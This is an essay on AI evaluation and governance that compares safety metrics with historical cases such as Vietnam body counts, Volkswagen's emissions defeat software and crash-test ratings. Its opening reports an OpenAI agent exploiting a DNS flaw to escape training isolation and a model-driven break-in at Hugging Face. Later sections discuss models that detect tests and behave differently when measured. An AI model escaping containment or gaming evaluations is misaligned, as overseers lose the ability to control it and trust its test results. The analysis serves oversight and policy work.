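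On September 20, an OpenAI agent working on a training task used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after that. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two more independent barriers. OpenAI presents the incident as an example of monitoring catching a failure of isolation.

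That is true, but a critic could use the same facts against the company. The isolation had failed again, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. The response was also slow by OpenAI's own standard. In August the company had said staff should pause a likely breach of a critical boundary if they could not dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes. The 35-second shutdown would not help much if people took two hours to order it. The automatic stop should help, though.

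Defenders of safety cases can reply that this is how the method should work. The critic could find the weakness because OpenAI had published the times and the rule, rather than only stating that the model had passed its containment test. Outsiders have already had some opportunity to look for such weaknesses, since METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own reports on the July incident.

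In November, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, conversations with employees, a dispute procedure, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules for publishing the results.

The reply is convincing only if the outsiders see the evidence against the case as well as the evidence for it, and can publish what they find. Access to employees helps, because someone who worked on the barriers may know about a problem the document leaves out. A company can also leave less room for later excuses by writing down in advance what would defeat its argument, such as any internet contact lasting more than a minute.

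But an assessor who finds a flaw has no power to stop the company from going ahead. OpenAI's leaders can reject even the advice of their own Safety Advisory Group, so an outside assessor who disagrees with them has to persuade them, their board or the public.

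## How far the historical comparison holds

In all the historical and AI cases, someone had to act on a number that other people produced. The cases differ in who gained from the number, who could check it, and what followed from it.

| Case | Number | Who reported it | Who gained, and from what | How people used it | Who could check it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured destruction | Damage US forces could do after a Soviet first strike | McNamara's analysts | McNamara from a low requirement, the services from a high one | Information and justification | The services and the Joint Chiefs | It helped limit nuclear forces |
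| PPBS in civilian agencies | Costs and outputs of programs | The agencies | Hardly anyone | Information | The Bureau of the Budget, but rarely Congress | Many officials ignored it, and it ended in 1971 |
| Body counts | Enemy dead | The units that fought | Officers and headquarters, from high counts | Information, target and justification | Almost nobody | Officers inflated counts, and attrition failed |
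| Hamlet Evaluation System | Letter ratings of hamlets | District advisers | Washington, from high scores; advisers gained little | Information and justification | Vietnamese survey teams, in selected hamlets | Trends were useful, but the headline figure misled people |
| Air strikes | Overall hamlet grades | Advisers, through a computer | Apparently nobody | Information | Nobody who saw only the grades | Bombing made hamlets less secure |
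| Compute thresholds | Operations used in training | Developers | Developers near the threshold, from low counts | Trigger | Regulators, if they can get chip and cloud records | The count is fairly sound, but the threshold is out of date |
| Benchmarks | Share of tasks solved | Developers and independent testers | Developers, from high scores on useful skills and low ones on dangerous skills | Information, target and justification | Anyone with access to the model and the tasks | Scores show progress but rank the best models poorly |
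| Capability thresholds | Test results and expert judgments | Developers | Developers, from staying below the threshold | Trigger in form, judgment in practice | Outsiders whom the company admits | Companies added safeguards but loosened some promises |

### What recurs

Of the five historical cases, the body count best fits the usual warning about metrics, but it is the only one in which false reporting clearly did much of the damage. The hamlet advisers mostly lacked information, and the civilian agencies often had no results to inflate. The air strike planners responded badly to grades that may have been fairly accurate.

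Goodhart's law therefore explains less of this history than one might expect. Even if a regulator removed every incentive to cheat, reporters might not know the answer, and the regulator might respond badly to a correct one.

A number's trustworthiness seems to depend more on what people gain by changing it, and how easily they can do so unnoticed, than on whether it is formally a trigger. No rule made anything happen when a body count reached a certain level, but body counts became the least trustworthy of the historical numbers because careers depended on them. Triggers leave the least room for judgment, but the compute count is a trigger and is still one of the easier numbers to trust.

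Assured destruction was a very weak proxy for deterrence, because nobody could test it, but it still worked fairly well in budgeting. McNamara and the services wanted different answers and had to argue over the same damage table. Few people in the chain of command had reason to dispute body counts, because nearly all of them preferred a high figure. Rival companies and independent testers have reason to dispute benchmark scores, but capability thresholds have fewer critics because rivals seldom see the tests.

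### Where AI is easier to check

A firefight happens once, whereas an evaluator can run an AI model on the same task a thousand times and change one condition at a time.

Evaluators can also compare results with and without an AI model, whereas Upward Bound's officials could not make such a comparison for their program. Anthropic made one in its biological weapons experiment. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, an essay from a Washington research institute, recommends these "uplift studies" for military AI. Regulators need them too. A draft of the California report on frontier AI advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) criticized much of the draft but praised this part.

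Outsiders can often afford to repeat a test. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports what it cost to run HELM, a set of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022. The fees came to $38,000, with two companies waiving theirs, and the open models took 20,000 hours of chip time. Assuming $2 an hour, the total was about $78,000, or $2,600 per model. Researchers used to run older benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours, so this is a burden for a university. But it is a small fraction of the roughly $14 million that a training run at the European threshold might cost.

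In Vietnam, the advisers knew least about the most dangerous hamlets because the war kept them away. Evaluators of AI models can also be denied access, though by companies rather than by war. An outsider needs the developer's permission to repeat a test on an unreleased model, such as the one mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Most of the historical errors came from people who made or passed on reports. A model that recognizes a test creates a different problem because its behavior changes while it is being measured.

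The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

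The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, so repeating their test would not have exposed the cheating. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues argue that the cheating was possible because emissions tests followed a standard form and treated the car as a black box. Many AI benchmarks have both features.

Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road instead. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that these results led federal and state regulators to investigate. When the regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3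 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

A road test for AI would mean watching models in ordinary use, and it would be harder in at least two ways. Volkswagen's excess pollution came out during all normal driving, so two cars were enough to raise the alarm. A model's dangerous behavior might be rare. If it occurs independently in a share *p* of conversations, the number that evaluators must examine for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one case is about

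*n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

For behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, that is 300,000 conversations, and someone still has to recognize the bad one.

Volkswagen's regulators could also demand an explanation from a company that knew what its software did. A model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer might not know there was anything to disclose. Contag and colleagues found the cheating code in the cars' software, but a model has no single line of code that evaluators can look for. Still, the experiments that removed thoughts about testing showed that evaluators have some access to a model's workings.

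### Faster change and less command

AI developers can also train directly against a score, which is close to trying thousands of versions of an AI system and keeping the one that scores best. An officer in Vietnam could invent 250 enemy dead, but he couldn't try thousands of versions of his battalion. In the simple model of test preparation, automated training lowers *c*, the cost of raising a score without improving the property behind it.

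The things McNamara's analysts counted changed slowly, so they could use much the same map of Soviet cities from one budget to the next. The first hamlet rating form lasted three years, while SWE-Bench Pro went from hard to nearly saturated in eight months. A missile is also built for one purpose, whereas Weidinger and colleagues write that developers deliberately make generative AI open-ended, so evaluators can't easily say what it should be good at.

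A regulator also has less authority over AI companies than McNamara had over the Pentagon. He could overrule the services, and he had his own analysts. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025), in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, describe a workshop whose participants worried that government lacks AI expertise and has few sources of up-to-date technical advice outside the large technology companies.

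Commanding the people who report numbers does not guarantee that the numbers are accurate. Westmoreland commanded the American officers who reported body counts, but he and his superiors also wanted to see success. An outside regulator gets less information but has less reason to welcome a flattering report. This advantage shrinks if the regulator's own government wants its AI companies to win, as France and Germany showed when they pressed for a higher compute threshold.

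### Crash tests that kept working

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, began crash-testing new cars and publishing ratings in 1995. Carmakers design their cars to get good ratings, so by Goodhart's law the ratings should have lost much of their meaning.

IIHS's crash test ratings seem to have saved many lives. IIHS (2026) estimates that the improvements carmakers made in response to them saved 48,352 people between 1999 and 2024. It compared death rates in cars with good and worse ratings, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had not grown. IIHS was judging its own program, and some of these improvements might have come anyway. But the ratings do predict deaths. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) adjusted for the type and weight of the car and for differences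 between drivers. It found that drivers of cars rated good in one test were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

The finer distinctions between grades were less informative about death risk. Drivers of cars rated acceptable, one grade below good, had an 11 percent lower risk than drivers of cars rated poor, almost as large a reduction as for good cars. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that the 5 percent reduction for cars rated marginal, the next grade down, was not statistically significant.

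Carmakers did take advantage of this test, which struck only the driver's side when IIHS introduced it in 2012. In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed in 13 inches farther than it had on the driver's side. This was not simply cheating, because IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that meant faster improvements. IIHS then added a passenger-side rating. IIHS (2017) reports that many cars already had better passenger airbags, apparently designed with the new test in mind. By 2023, virtually every car it tested earned good ratings on both sides.

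The two SUVs that IIHS checked showed no such gap between the two sides in an older crash test with a wider overlap. Carmakers sell many of the same models in countries that drive on the left, where the driver sits on the other side and testers hit that side instead. Having a second tester with a different test made it pointless to strengthen only one side.

Preparing a car for a crash test mostly makes it safer, because a passenger compartment that survives hitting a barrier also tends to survive hitting a tree. In the model's terms, much of *P* belongs in *T*. Testers could also learn from road deaths what their tests missed. IIHS added the 2012 test after finding that small overlap crashes caused about a quarter of the serious and fatal injuries to drivers in frontal crashes of cars rated good in the older test.

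AI evaluators have no equivalent data on real outcomes for the worst risks, since nobody wants to wait for a series of catastrophes to find out whether a test predicts them. For more common harms, they could collect incident reports. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a database of side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to new dosage advice for teenage boys. But AI tests could go out of date before evaluators had collected enough reports. The share of cars rated good in the 2012 crash test took about a decade to rise from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, which left enough time to collect data on deaths while the test was still useful.

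Legal standards for cars have a similar record. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), credits federal rules with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019 and estimates their benefits at $17.3 trillion and their costs at about $1 trillion. NHTSA writes these rules, so it too was judging its own work. Carmakers certify their own compliance, much as AI developers count their own training compute. But NHTSA also monitors cars, and by the early 1980s its work had led to the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tires.

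### Why officials turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that outsiders' distrust often leads officials to adopt numerical rules. An official without an electoral mandate can be accused of favoritism, and a decision made by the numbers "has at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal." On this view, the wide use of a number is poor evidence that it is accurate.

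Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. According to *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), a project's benefits had to exceed its costs, but officials could negotiate what to include. Suppose a dam costs $50 million and brings $46 million in benefits. Its benefit-cost ratio is 0.92, so the project fails the test. If the engineers add $5 million in benefits for recreational boating, the ratio rises to 1.02 and the project passes. The Corps and its rival, the Bureau of Reclamation, each produced analyses that favored its own interests.

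Yet the ratio also gave opponents, such as railroads that competed with the waterways, something more specific to dispute than an engineer's declaration that the dam was worthwhile.

Relying on officials' discretion can also fail. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book, contrasts the American approach with a British one. It blames Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely on government complacency, including the failure to build a database of affected cattle and herds.

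Companies can also capture officials who have discretion. Participants in Lempert and colleagues' workshop discussed large AI companies' proposals for licensing, which might have kept smaller rivals out. A compute threshold applies to favored and unfavored companies alike. Companies still lobby, but much of their lobbying shifts to the choice of the threshold, which outsiders can watch more easily than dozens of separate decisions.

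Porter's *Our touching faith in numbers* gives a newer example of manipulating a figure without falsifying anything. During the pandemic, President Trump realized that he could reduce the measured incidence of COVID-19 by testing less. An AI company whose duties depended only on its test results would also be tempted to test less. The EU's compute threshold reduces that temptation by requiring tests regardless of what the company expects to find.

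### The trouble with famous failures

Several writers have drawn the Vietnam parallel. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) uses it to warn commanders against depending on AI to plan operations. He retells an apocryphal story in which Pentagon officials feed all their data into a computer in 1967, ask when they will win in Vietnam, and are told that they won in 1965.

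Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, also cites Kinnard's survey of generals, in which only 2 percent, or about two of those who replied, considered the body count an effective measure. The warning is sound for war, where an enemy reacts and much of what matters is hard to count. But Gallitelli treats the body count as a product of McNamara's rational management style, although McNamara's own analysts used numbers to argue that attrition would fail. The parallel is also of little use for judging a law that counts training compute, since no enemy is trying to mislead the person counting.

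CSIS starts from a similar concern about the confusion of war but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Pentagon needs more AI metrics. It found that only about 2 percent of benchmarking studies concerned defense. CSIS wants to test how well models grasp a commander's intent, as the military would test junior staff officers. One of its proposed measures, the time saved on a decision, could mislead as body counts did if a staff earned praise for producing bad plans quickly. CSIS recognizes that faster answers aren't always better and would also measure errors.

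People can cite a single famous failure to argue for using fewer numbers or better ones. A single failure also can't show how often numerical rules fail, because people write more about disasters than about rules that work. Suppose 10 of 100 numerical rules fail badly, and historians write about eight of the failures and five of the successes. About 62 percent of the cases their readers see will be failures, although the true failure rate is 10 percent.

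RAND has tried to draw on history more carefully. Gunashekar, Parks and colleagues (2019), in *Oversight of emerging science and technology*, drew eight lessons from ten examples from different countries, periods and fields. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Influential people had already proposed copying some of the ways governments and others managed these technologies. Vermeer lists how each resembles AI and differs from it, and concludes that none is a perfect match.

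Vermeer found that governments have controlled physical things, such as the material for nuclear weapons, much better than software or knowledge. For AI, this favors thresholds based on training compute, which requires thousands of chips, over rules that depend on stopping the spread of a finished model.

There is little evidence yet that studying history improves AI policy. In Lempert and colleagues' workshop, 12 participants discussed hopeful futures in the morning, heard three historical case studies over lunch, and took a broader view of policy in the afternoon. But the workshop had no comparison group that skipped the history, and the morning's discussion alone might have broadened their view. The organizers want future workshops to test whether the history helps.

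### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) take a more favorable lesson from the Cold War in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They look back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let society decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept, and use the prospect of an arms race with China to justify weaker thresholds, especially for military systems.

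Khlaaf and Myers West identify a real gap in AI rules. Under California's SB 53, for example, the developer chooses its own capability thresholds. But they overstate how democratically thresholds were set during the Cold War. They write that American safety thresholds came largely from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. That may be true of nuclear power plants, but McNamara set his threshold for nuclear war in secret memoranda.

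The nuclear thresholds would also be hard to reuse. Starr proposed limiting a person's yearly risk of death from nuclear power to one in 10,000, about the level people accept in everyday life. That limit would allow one death a year among 10,000 neighbors of a plant, but 10,000 deaths a year among 100 million users of an AI model. Starr distinguished the risk to one person from the risk of many deaths at once, and a threshold for AI would have to cover both.

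Engineers can also use long records of similar parts to estimate how often a pump or valve will fail. AI evaluators have no such record for a new model, so even if a legislature agreed on an acceptable level of risk, it could not yet tell whether a model met it.
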